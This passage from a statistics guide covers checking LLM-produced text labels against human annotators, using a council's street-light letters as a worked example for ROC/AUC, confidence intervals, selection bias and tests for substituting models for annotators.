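The researcher can instead ask the model how confident it is. A "no" with 90% confidence becomes a score of 0.10 for "yes". If the model gives only a few distinct numbers, many texts tie and the curve has only a few points. Straight lines connect them, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) explains. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini gave a readable confidence for only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems, and the values were almost constant.

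A rating scale has a similar problem, because a model that rates from 1 to 5 how well a letter fits the category can give only five different scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking an LLM judge's single most likely rating produced more ties than any other method tested. Averaging the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, worked better but again requires token probabilities.

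With any model, you can score a text by running the same prompt repeatedly and taking the share of "yes" answers. Ten runs allow eleven scores, but most texts may score either 0 or 1. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a small open model answered each of 2,000 items ten times and was right every time on 48% of them and wrong every time on 36%. A yes/no annotator that consistent would give about 85% of texts a score of 0 or 1, and the ROC curve would hardly differ from the one-point curve you get from a single run.

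Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared most of these sources on five text classification datasets. Their AUC is the chance that a correct label has higher confidence than an incorrect one. It doesn't measure whether positives score above negatives, but it shows how much information each kind of score carries. The averages below cover nine of their eleven models.

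| Source of the confidence score | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the labels | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, and reading the probability of "True" | 0.74 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Share of ten runs that agree | 0.57 |
| No score | 0.50 |

Stated confidence also did worse than token probabilities in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.70 compared with 0.71 to 0.87 on about 2,500 questions. Repeated runs sometimes do better. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, which used 50 difficult science questions, repeated runs ranked first by one measure and stated confidence by another, but all the differences were within wide intervals. In *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), a study of extracting information from documents, agreement over five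 runs had an AUC 3.9 points higher than token probabilities.

Scores that work for one category can also fail on the next. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label. On features of Indian English dialect, the labels it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 92% of the time. On empathy in peer-support conversations, it was that confident about 78% of the items and right on only 38% of those, hardly better than its 37% on the whole task. (The "AUC" in their results is the area under a plot of accuracy against the share of texts labelled, so readers should not compare it with an ROC area.)

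### Drawing the curve by hand

Suppose the council's model scores ten letters, five of which people have labelled positive. To draw the curve:

1. Sort the letters from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Start at the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is so high that the model flags nothing.
3. Lower the cut-off past one score at a time. Move up by 1/5 for each positive letter and right by 1/5 for each negative one.
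4. If letters tie, count them all before plotting the next point, which gives a sloping line.

| Letter | Score | Human label | Sensitivity at this cut-off | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | Positive | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0.92 | Positive | 40% | 0% |
| C | 0.88 | Negative | 40% | 20% |
| D | 0.81 | Positive | 60% | 20% |
| E | 0.70 | Positive | 80% | 20% |
| F | 0.55 | Negative | 80% | 40% |
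| G | 0.40 | Positive | 100% | 60% |
| H | 0.40 | Negative | 100% | 60% |
| I | 0.20 | Negative | 100% | 80% |
| J | 0.05 | Negative | 100% | 100% |

Letters G and H share a score, so no cut-off can flag one without the other. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, treat ties the same way. They also warn that the software requires higher scores to mean "more positive". Some of the systems they tested give high scores to good translations, but the positives were translations with errors, so they had to reverse the sign of those scores first.

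### Computing AUC by counting pairs

AUC is also the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so it can be calculated without measuring the area on the plot. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists and showed that the long-established Wilcoxon statistic measures the same thing. The calculation compares every positive with every negative, counts 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and averages over all pairs. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) applies the same formula to LLM scores for conference papers.

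The ten letters form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one positive and one negative. A and B score higher than all five negatives. D and E score higher than four each, because C is above them. G scores higher than two and ties with H, which counts as half. The total is 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2.5 = 20.5, so the AUC is 20.5 / 25 = 0.82. If the model had returned only yes or no, with "yes" for scores above 0.5, its sensitivity would be 80% and its specificity 60%, and the area under the resulting one-point ROC curve would be 0.70.

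Changing one human label can change the ROC curve and AUC substantially, even when the model's scores stay the same. Letter C might complain that a street is too dark at night without mentioning a broken light. If a second annotator labelled it positive, there would be six positives and four negatives, so each step up would shrink to 1/6 and each step right would grow to 1/4. The curve would rise to a sensitivity of 83% before its first false positive, and AUC would be 22.5 / 24, or 0.94. If the annotators instead changed letter A from positive to negative, AUC would fall to 15.5 / 24, or 0.65.

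Even a precise AUC may not be enough for a practical decision, because it averages over cut-offs that nobody would use. As Garland and Berger note, two curves that cross can have the same area. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for finding a model's mistakes in school mathematics problems. For one model, the AUCs did not establish a difference between the scores, but one score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the mistakes when a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers. A council with time to read 5% of its letters should compare sensitivity at the cut-off that flags 5%.

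### The Hanley–McNeil standard error

Fifteen positives and 15 negatives form 225 pairs, but they are not 225 independent tests. If one positive letter has an unusually low score, it loses many of its 15 comparisons at once. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that allows for this, where A is the AUC, P the number of positives and N the number of negatives:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)}

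Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative. Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Researchers can estimate both directly from the data or use a common approximation based on exponential distributions: Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

With an AUC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225. For 15 positives and 15 negatives:

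SE = √{[0.1275 + 14 × 0.0166 + 14 × 0.0586] / 225} = √0.00525 = 0.072

The 95% interval is 0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.072, or about 0.71 to 0.99. Treating the pairs as independent would have given a standard error of 0.024, a third of the correct size.

With 5 positives and 25 negatives, still 30 letters in total, the standard error rises to 0.113 and the interval runs from 0.63 to 1.07. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the normal approximation fails here, as the Wald interval did for sensitivity.

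### Intervals that stay below 1

The usual fix is to calculate the interval on a scale with no upper limit. The logit of A is ln[A / (1 − A)], and its standard error is roughly SE / [A(1 − A)]. For 15 positives and 15 negatives, the logit is 1.73 with a standard error of 0.57. The interval on that scale runs from 0.62 to 2.85, which converts back to an AUC of 0.65 to 0.95.

| Positives | Negatives | Ordinary interval for an AUC of 0.85 | Logit interval |
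|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.63 to 1.07 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.69 to 1.01 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| 117 | 117 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.89 |

With five positives, an AUC of 0.85 is compatible with anything from guessing to near-perfect separation.

Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, tested confidence intervals for the AUC on 10,000 simulated datasets per setting. With 40 cases, half of them positive, and a true AUC of 0.9, three ordinary intervals, including the one that the statistics package SAS reported, contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. The logit interval contained it about 95% of the time or slightly more, and also performed well when the researchers reduced the scores to five categories. It did less well when positives and negatives had very different spreads,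 and its median coverage fell to 89% when positives had half the variance of negatives.

Researchers often combine the logit with DeLong's standard error, which they calculate directly from the data. For each positive, they find the share of negatives it outscores, and for each negative, the share of positives that outscore it. They divide the variance of the first set of shares by the number of positives and the variance of the second by the number of negatives, add the two results and take the square root. For the ten letters, the positives' shares are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, and the negatives' are 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1. The standard error is 0.14, and the logit interval around 0.82 runs from 0.40 to 0.97. Because this interval includes 0.5, the area expected from random scores, the ten letters don't rule out that the model's scores are random.

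Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, found that this combination had close to 95% coverage with as few as 63 cases, but its intervals are still wide at that size. The paper's formula requires 412 cases, half of them positive, for an 80% chance that the lower limit will be above 0.85 when the true AUC is 0.9.

A published paper may give only an AUC and the total number of texts, n. Kottas and colleagues offer a formula for this situation:

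A ± [1.96 × √{A(1 − A) / (0.75n − 1)} + 1/(2n)]

For an AUC of 0.85 on 30 texts, this method gives an interval of 0.68 to 1.02, whose upper limit a reader would cut off at 1. The method is suitable only when the two groups are similar in size. When one group was nine times the size of the other, the interval's median coverage was 78%.

None of these methods works when every positive outscores every negative. The observed AUC is then 1, its logit is undefined, and the formula above gives a far too narrow interval of 0.98 to 1 for 30 texts. Pairing each positive with a different negative gives a cautious lower limit. With 15 positives and 15 negatives, there are 15 independent pairs. If the true AUC is A, the chance that the positive scores higher in every pair is A¹⁵, which is below 5% when A is below 0.82. Perfect separation of these 30 texts therefore shows only that the AUC is probably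 above 0.82. With five positives and five negatives, the limit is 0.55.

As with sensitivity and specificity, the precision of an AUC estimate depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Garland and Berger scored 460 translated segments with an LLM-based system and found an AUC of 0.833 ± 0.061. Only 62 segments were free of errors. Their interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples positives and negatives separately, and they warn that it doesn't account for disagreement between annotators.

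AUC does not depend on prevalence, so a researcher can balance the sample to narrow the interval, but finding the extra positives is difficult. If the council searches only the letters the model scored highest, the positives it adds will mostly be ones the model scores highly, and the AUC will be too high.

### When the classifier learned from the same sample

In a 2010 bioinformatics simulation study, AUC estimates from small samples were much less accurate than these intervals suggest. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on artificial data and on measurements of gene activity. They estimated each classifier's AUC from the training sample, using the training cases themselves, cross-validation (training on part of the sample and testing on the rest) or the bootstrap, and compared the estimates with the true AUC. The differences were considerable in small samples. Even with up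 to 100 cases, the estimated and true values were only weakly correlated, so a higher estimated AUC did not reliably indicate a better classifier.

The researchers also proved that the estimated AUC varies more than the estimated error rate in one special case, but this isn't true in general. For example, with 15 positives, 15 negatives, normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.85, the standard error is about 0.072 for AUC and 0.077 for the error rate at the best cut-off.

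The comparison with LLM annotation is limited because the researchers trained and tested those classifiers on the same small sample. Each new sample produced a different classifier with a different true AUC. An LLM not tuned on the council's letters has one true AUC, and the letters are new to it, so the AUC estimate is subject only to ordinary sampling error.

The weak correlation reappears when researchers compare several prompts. Suppose ten prompts have true AUCs spread evenly from 0.83 to 0.87, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.07. If the errors are independent, the correlation between estimated and true AUC is below 0.2, so the ranking is mostly noise. Prompts tested on the same letters tend to make some of the same mistakes, which makes the ranking somewhat more reliable.

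The simulation results apply more directly to a team that trains its own classifier on a few dozen labels. *A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009) found that many standard forms of cross-validation give biased or highly variable AUCs with samples this small, and recommends leave-pair-out cross-validation. In this method, the team holds out one positive and one negative, trains on the rest, and checks whether the positive scores higher. It repeats this for every such pair, so 15 positives and 15 negatives require 225 training runs.

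### Choosing a cut-off or a prompt on the same labels

To turn scores into labels, a council has to pick a cut-off, and 0.5 may be a poor choice. In *Beyond Logprobs*, a cut-off of 0.5 accepted nearly everything for each of three simple confidence scores. In the study of medical questions, the best cut-off for GPT-3.5's stated confidence was 98%.

Researchers can look for a better cut-off in the validation sample, but the accuracy they measure on that same sample will be too high. A cut-off of 0.70 labels eight of the ten letters correctly, more than any other, partly because it happens to fall between E and F. A different cut-off might do best on another ten letters. Even if the scores were random, the best cut-off on 15 positives and 15 negatives would label 60% of the letters correctly on average, although the true accuracy is 50%. With five of each, the average is 65%.

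AUC avoids this problem because it does not require a cut-off, but choosing the prompt with the highest AUC or accuracy brings it back. Suppose ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, are tested on the same 30 texts. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will get about 27 texts right on average, a score of almost 91%. Its confidence interval will be misleading too. The whole Wilson interval is above 80% if a prompt gets 29 or 30 texts right, which happens about 1% of the time for a single prompt but 10% of the time for the best of ten.

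Real prompts produce many of the same errors, which reduces the exaggeration. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the best score would average roughly 87%.

Ibrahim and Zaki faced this problem when they compared Jev with whichever LLM did best on each task. Jev's F1 for recognising character types in films was 7.1 points lower, with an interval from 14.4 points lower to 0.3 higher. When they chose the best LLM again in every bootstrap resample, the interval became 15.5 to 1.4 points lower, so Jev no longer looked comparable. This method accounts for uncertainty about which LLM is best, but it still scores each winner on the texts used to select it, so it does not remove the exaggeration in the winner's score.

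The reliable remedy is the separate final measurement that Fang and colleagues recommend, with both the prompt and the cut-off fixed beforehand. If the researcher labels 30 more texts and the winning prompt gets 24 right, the unbiased estimate is 80%, with a Wilson interval from 63% to 90%. That doubles the labelling and still leaves a wide interval.

A researcher who can't get more labels can use a bootstrap, choosing the prompt on the texts drawn in each resample and scoring it on the texts left out, which are a little over a third of the sample. Repeating this many times and averaging the scores uses every label for both choosing and scoring. The average describes how well the selection procedure works on a slightly smaller sample, which may differ from the accuracy of the prompt the researcher finally uses.

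## When human annotators disagree with each other

Labelling more letters narrows every interval described so far, but it doesn't correct wrong human labels. If a person mislabels a letter and the model gets it right, the model's label counts as an error. It counts as correct if the model makes the same mistake as the person.

### How wrong reference labels change a model's score

Suppose a council employee labels 1,000 letters, 250 of which actually report a broken street light. The employee finds 225 of the 250 and wrongly marks 30 of the other 750 as positive, so the reference labels contain 255 positives and 745 negatives.

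A model that labelled all 1,000 letters correctly would flag only 225 of the 255 supposed positives, and its measured sensitivity would be 88%. It would also flag the 25 reports that the staff member missed, which lowers its measured specificity to 97%. Less accurate models can come out either too low or too high:

| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
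|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 88% | 97% |
| Makes mistakes unrelated to the staff member's | 80% | 90% | 72% | 88% |
| Repeats all the staff member's mistakes and adds others | 80% | 90% | 90% | 94% |

Both imperfect models miss 50 reports and wrongly flag 75 other letters, yet their measured sensitivities differ by 18 points. In practice, annotators and models are quite likely to make some of the same mistakes. For example, a letter that says "The corner by the school is pitch black again" reports a broken light without mentioning one, so a hurried annotator and a model may both miss it. Annotators who see the model's label before choosing their own can also copy its mistakes.

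Annotator errors distort measured performance more for rare categories. If only 50 of the 1,000 letters reported a broken light, a staff member with the same error rates would find 45 of them and wrongly include 38 others. A perfect model would then have a measured sensitivity of 54%, because nearly half of the reference positives would be wrong.

If three people label every letter and their errors are independent, taking the majority label removes most of these errors. At the original 25% prevalence, the perfect model's measured sensitivity would rise from 88% to about 99%. A majority vote doesn't help if all three people misread the codebook in the same way.

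### Comparing the model with a person

A low score may come from a poor model, from poor reference labels, or from a task on which nobody agrees. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know how well a person would have scored. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) includes a task in which people sorted pairs of associated words, such as "shark" and "sharp", into 16 kinds of relationship. Two people chose the same kind only 33% of the time. The best LLM matched the majority's choice on 39% of the pairs, but because people agreed so rarely, this low score does not show that the model was poor.

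Those two percentages are not quite comparable, because a majority label is less erratic than one person's label and therefore easier to match. A fair comparison scores the person and the model against the same other annotators. Cohen's kappa and similar measures don't provide this comparison, because they describe agreement within a group and don't specify how much agreement is enough for a model to replace a person.

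### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues built their test around that comparison. Suppose three trained staff members, Amir, Beth and Carl, and the model all label the same 60 letters.

1. **Leave one annotator out.** Start with Amir. For each letter, work out what share of the others (Beth and Carl) chose the model's label and what share chose Amir's.
2. **Compare the model with that person.** The model gets a point if its share is at least as high as Amir's, and Amir gets a point if his is at least as high as the model's. Both score when they tie. Suppose the model does better on 4 letters, Amir does better on 5, and they tie on 51. The model then has 55 points out of 60 (92%) and Amir has 56 (93%).
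3. **Apply the cost margin.** Human labels cost more, so subtract a margin from Amir's result. The suggested margins are 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. With 15, Amir's 93% becomes 78%.
4. **Test the difference.** A paired t-test checks whether the model's 92% is above 78% by more than chance would explain.
5. **Repeat and correct for multiple tests.** Leave out Beth, then Carl. Three tests give three chances of a lucky win, so the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure sets stricter limits: 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the middle one and 0.027 for the largest. The model beats every annotator up to the largest p-value that meets its limit.
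6. **Compute the winning rate.** This is the share of annotators the model beats, and the model passes if it is at least 50%.

For the t-test, each letter counts as +1 if Amir does better, −1 if the model does better and 0 for a tie. The mean is 1/60, or 0.017, and the standard deviation is 0.39:

t = (0.017 − 0.15) / (0.39 / √60) ≈ −2.65

The one-sided p-value is about 0.005. If the p-values for Beth and Carl were 0.012 and 0.20, the model would beat Amir and Beth but not Carl. Its winning rate would be 67%, and it would pass.

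This result depends heavily on the margin. With the 10-point margin for crowd workers, the p-value for Amir would be 0.052 and the model would no longer beat him. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 30 points, and almost none did with margins below 5 points. Anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can therefore usually get the answer they want.

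A 15-point margin is a considerable concession to the model. If the model beats Amir with that margin, then per 1,000 letters, the number on which he does better probably exceeds the number on which the model does better by less than 150. The margin is set highest for experts because their time costs the most, although their tasks may also be the ones where mistakes matter most.

### Requirements and results

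The test needs at least three annotators, because with two, "the others" would be a single person. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 texts, and at least 30 for the t-test to be valid. In their resampling experiments, the best model for each dataset usually began to pass before 100 texts with a 20-point margin, and in half the cases before 50. With a 10-point margin, it typically needed 100 to 150 texts, and on three datasets it never passed. A researcher with 40 letters can run the test, but a good model may well fail unless the margin is large.

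Where only one expert is available, the researcher can recruit non-experts and test whether the model or the non-experts match the expert better.

Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. The table shows the model with the best average score in step 2 for each of the five tasks with fixed categories.

| Task | Two annotators agree | Model matches majority label | Margin | Winning rate |
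|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two words | 33% | 39% | 10 points | 50% (pass) |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 69% | 63% | 20 points | 75% (pass) |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 66% | 68% | 20 points | 0% (fail) |
| Framing of climate articles | 79% | 80% | 15 points | 100% (pass) |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 86% | 91% | 10 points | 90% (pass) |

An accuracy of 39% was enough to pass in one task, but 68% was not enough in another, so accuracy alone would not have predicted the outcome well. The failure doesn't prove that the model judged chatbot conversations worse than the experts did, because there were only three experts, with about 82 conversations each.

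At least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets when the prompt contained only instructions. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised this to nine, with the news summary ratings as the addition. The chatbot conversations were the only dataset on which no model passed.

A model can pass the test on a whole dataset and still do much worse on some parts of it than others. All the models that could process images passed the test for the colours of skin lesions but struggled with their shape. In the emotional support task, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten questions. A council that wants labels for street lights, potholes and noise should test the model on each category separately.

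### Rare categories and weak annotators

When one label dominates, ties can let a program pass even if it misses every case of the rarer label. Suppose only 3 of the 60 letters report a broken light and all three staff members label every letter correctly. A program that never flags a letter would do worse than each of them on 3 letters and tie on the other 57. With the 15-point margin, it would beat all three and pass with a winning rate of 100%.

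Something close to this happened in the news summary dataset, where experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Of the models tested, only a small Mistral model gave the top score about as often, and it passed on consistency with a much higher average score than the others.

Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that weights each text by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. The 3 positive letters together then count as much as the 57 negative ones, and the program that never flags anything fails the test. The unweighted test is close to useless for rare categories, so researchers should treat the correction as part of the procedure. Weighting adds no information, however, so the result still depends mostly on the 3 positive letters.

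The other danger is weak annotators. A model can pass more easily when it is compared with people who label carelessly, and someone who wanted a pass could recruit such people on purpose. Careless labels also add noise, which makes it harder for a mediocre model to pass, but a model that is only better than bad annotators can still pass. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and, if agreement was low, to use more texts and a margin below 10 points.

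### The Statistical Turing Test

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a whole group of annotators, replace one person's labels with the model's, and calculate it again. They repeat this for each person, on many bootstrap samples of the texts. The model passes if the average alpha with a replacement is equivalent to the all-human alpha, meaning that the difference lies within a margin in both directions.

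To set the margin, the researcher has two separate groups of people label the same texts, then multiplies the difference between the groups' alphas by a fraction such as 0.5. The test therefore needs at least four annotators, and He and colleagues recommend at least 80 texts.

They tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on film ratings and on the truthfulness of political statements about COVID-19:

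| | Film ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the tested group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model replacing one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels replacing one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 (pass) | 0.155 (fail) |

The model failed on the political statements, although alpha barely changed. He and colleagues attribute the failure to narrow margins and greater variation between people, and they suggest that models are better at imitating common tastes than at checking facts.

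The evidence for that second explanation is weak. In a group of 43, swapping one person changes alpha very little whoever the replacement is, and even random labels lowered it by only 0.008. Random labels also failed, but their p-value of 0.092 was closer to passing than the model's. The margin is also unstable, because two groups that happen to agree equally well would give a margin of zero, and then nothing could pass. Since the formula counts every bootstrap repetition as an observation, a researcher can lower the p-value by running more repetitions without collecting new labels.

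### AltRA-Test

Both tests require the same people to label many of the same texts, but crowd workers often label only a few, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs only three human labels per text, and any annotators can provide them. Three of these researchers also devised the alternative annotator test, so the new test partly revises their own work.

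1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the texts.
2. For each text in it, draw three of the human labels.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels, and subtract the first from the second.
5. Add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
6. Repeat several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

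This is a non-inferiority test, so the model may lower agreement by no more than the margin. If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, and alpha for the mixed panels has to stay reliably above 0.56. If people agree almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, the margin shrinks to 0.01. Because the margin depends on how much the human annotators disagree, the researcher does not have to decide whether they count as experts.

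To check the test, Omar and colleagues simulated annotators and models with known error rates, so they knew which models were more accurate than the annotators. With four categories, 88% of the better models passed on 100 texts and 98% passed on 200, while fewer than 5% of the worse models passed at any sample size tested. With two categories, 82% of the better models passed on 200 texts, and fewer passed on 100. If a council uses yes/no labels, a failure on 100 letters is therefore only weak evidence that the model is less accurate than its annotators.

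Omar and colleagues then tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. Not every model could process every kind of data, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model passed in 71 of these pairs (35%).

The number of passes rose to 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt for each dataset. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of up to five prompting methods on the same items they used for the test. Taking the majority answer from three prompts avoids that choice, and it produced 83 passes.

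Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness, the severity of hate speech, the quality of image captions or the intensity of loneliness. The level of human agreement did not determine the result, since every model failed on both persuasiveness, where alpha was 0.31, and loneliness, where it was 0.90.

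Models that passed with 300 items usually needed far fewer, with a median of 111 across models. The advice that about 100 items often suffice is based on this result. It applies only to models that are good enough to pass, and nobody knows beforehand which models those are.

One dataset contains small photographs whose correct categories are known, so the results could be checked against the truth. The average person labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but recognising objects in photographs is much more clear-cut than most text annotation.

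### The case against the earlier tests

Omar and colleagues' most practical objection is that many datasets do not meet the tests' requirements. Of their 20 datasets, nine met those of the alternative annotator test and only one met those of the Statistical Turing Test.

They also object that good models can fail the Statistical Turing Test. A model that labels more consistently than people raises the group's agreement, and it fails if the increase exceeds the margin. That rule makes sense for a study of how people vary, but not for a researcher who wants the best available labels. He and colleagues also leave open which fraction to use for the margin.

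The main complaint about the alternative annotator test is that it wastes data, because it runs a separate comparison for each annotator, while AltRA-Test pools everyone's labels. When the researchers held the share of wrongly accepted models equal in the simulations, more of the better models passed AltRA-Test than passed either of the other tests, and the gap was widest with few texts. When the simulated annotators tended towards a particular wrong label and the model did not, 18% of the worse models passed the alternative annotator test, compared with 2% for AltRA-Test.

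On real data the case is less clear. Both tests could be run on 94 model-dataset pairs, and they gave the same result on 68. For irony detection, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. For the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. Without known correct labels, nobody can tell which results were right. For now, a borderline pass on either test is weak evidence, and researchers could reasonably run both if their data allow it.

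### What a pass establishes

| Test | Data needed | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test | At least 3 people who label the same 50 to 100 texts | The model matches the other annotators about as well as at least half of the individual annotators do, allowing for the cost margin |
| Statistical Turing Test | At least 4 people in two groups, and 80 texts | Replacing one person with the model leaves the group's agreement about the same |
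| AltRA-Test | At least 3 labels per text from anyone, and about 100 texts | Replacing one of three human labels does not lower agreement by more than the margin |

These results don't show that the model's labels are correct. If Amir, Beth and Carl all overlook letters that mention darkness without mentioning a light, a model that overlooks them too will agree with everyone and pass easily. Finding the problem would take a better codebook or someone who knows which lights were broken.

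The test also compares the model with one person rather than a panel. If each annotator labels 90% of letters correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority label of three people is correct 97% of the time. A model as good as one annotator would make more than three times as many mistakes as that majority. A council that had planned to have three people label each letter would therefore lose accuracy by switching to the model, even if it passed the test.

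Passing the test means very little when human annotators hardly agree. Omar and colleagues simulated a model that labelled at random. It never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their own datasets fall below that threshold and account for 39 of the 201 pairs.

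A model can agree with annotators as a whole but disagree with some groups of them. In the study of chatbot safety, 123 people labelled every conversation, and Omar and colleagues divided them into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed for the annotators as a whole. Only one, Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, also passed in every subgroup. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. They failed narrowly, and 13 tests give a model many chances to fail by bad luck, so this is more a reason to investigate further than a firm finding of bias.

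### When several labels are reasonable

Annotators can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. For example, a sensible person may be able to label a letter that complains about a dark street either way. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy, meaning that the criteria allow more than one valid reading, so more than one label is reasonable.

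Most annotation tasks use forced choice, in which people must pick a single label. The alternative is to let them mark every label they find reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. An invented example shows what forced choice hides. Suppose people who find both labels reasonable pick "no" four times out of five when they have to choose:

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Pick "yes" when forced |
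|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Letter 2 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The forced choices are identical for both letters, but 70% of people accept "yes" for Letter 1 and only 30% accept it for Letter 2. Collecting more forced choices would never reveal this difference.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the researchers express this as a formula for each text:

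O = F × E × θ

θ is the distribution of response sets that people would give if they paid full attention. E is a table of the chances that a lapse of attention changes a person's set, and F is a table of the chances that someone with a given set picks each label. O is the distribution of labels that the researcher sees. Recovering θ from O requires knowing how people choose when they are torn, and forced-choice data contain no information about that.

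Forcing annotators to choose one label for an ambiguous item can lead a researcher to select the wrong judge if people and models resolve the doubt differently. For example, 70 of 100 letters might be clear, while a reasonable person could label the other 30 either way. When forced to choose, most people pick "no" for those 30.

| | Correct on 70 clear letters | "No" on 30 ambiguous letters | Agreement with forced choices | Reasonable labels |
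|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 68 | 10 | 78% | 98% |
| Judge B | 60 | 30 | 90% | 90% |

The usual check would select judge B, even though it makes ten real mistakes and judge A makes two. Judge B would be selected only because it tends to answer "no" in unclear cases, as people do.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs. They compared judges selected by agreement with forced-choice labels, the usual method, with judges selected using response sets. The usual method picked judges that performed as much as 31% worse, though that figure is the largest loss they found, not an average.

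A better codebook is the right solution when the researcher can define the category. If the council decides that complaints about darkness count as reports, the ambiguity disappears and forced choice works. This solution is less convincing for judgements such as whether a text is toxic or helpful, because a rule that settles every case would also change what the study measures.

For those tasks, the earlier version describes a simple change, which is to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever they find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. With yes/no labels, this records the same information as a response set. In a sample of 40 letters, it would at least show whether the model's apparent mistakes are on letters that annotators found clear or on letters they also found ambiguous.

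## How published studies check their LLM labels

The three tests above need at least three human labels per text, and many researchers have fewer. A simpler check is to have one or two people look at a few dozen items and count how often they agree with the model. The table lists checks from five studies published in 2025 and 2026. Each check covers one model or judge on one collection, so it is best read as a single case. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

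| What the LLM labelled | Items checked | Who checked, and how | Agreement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details in clinical-trial protocols | 24, random | Two experts, both reviewing the LLM's answer | 24 of 24 | 86% to 100% |
| The same details | 40 with the lowest LLM confidence | Two experts, sharing the review | 35 of 40 | 74% to 95% |
| Whether a response contained made-up code | 138, from across models and topics | The researchers, blind, then re-examining disagreements | 130 of 138 | 89% to 97% |
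| How the made-up code would fail | 30 | The researchers, blind | 29 of 30 | 83% to 99% |
| Posts about chatbots and mental health | 162 instances from 100 posts, random | Two researchers, reviewing the LLM's tags | Alpha of 0.91 to 1.00 | No counts to calculate from |
| Quality of explanations of COBOL code | About 25 per model | Seven experts, one per item, scoring separately from the LLM | Alignment of 0.74 and 0.76 | No counts to calculate from |
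| Whether an e-commerce agent succeeded | 100, stratified | Six recruited participants, three per item, blind | 76 of 100 | 67% to 83% |

### Clinical-trial protocols

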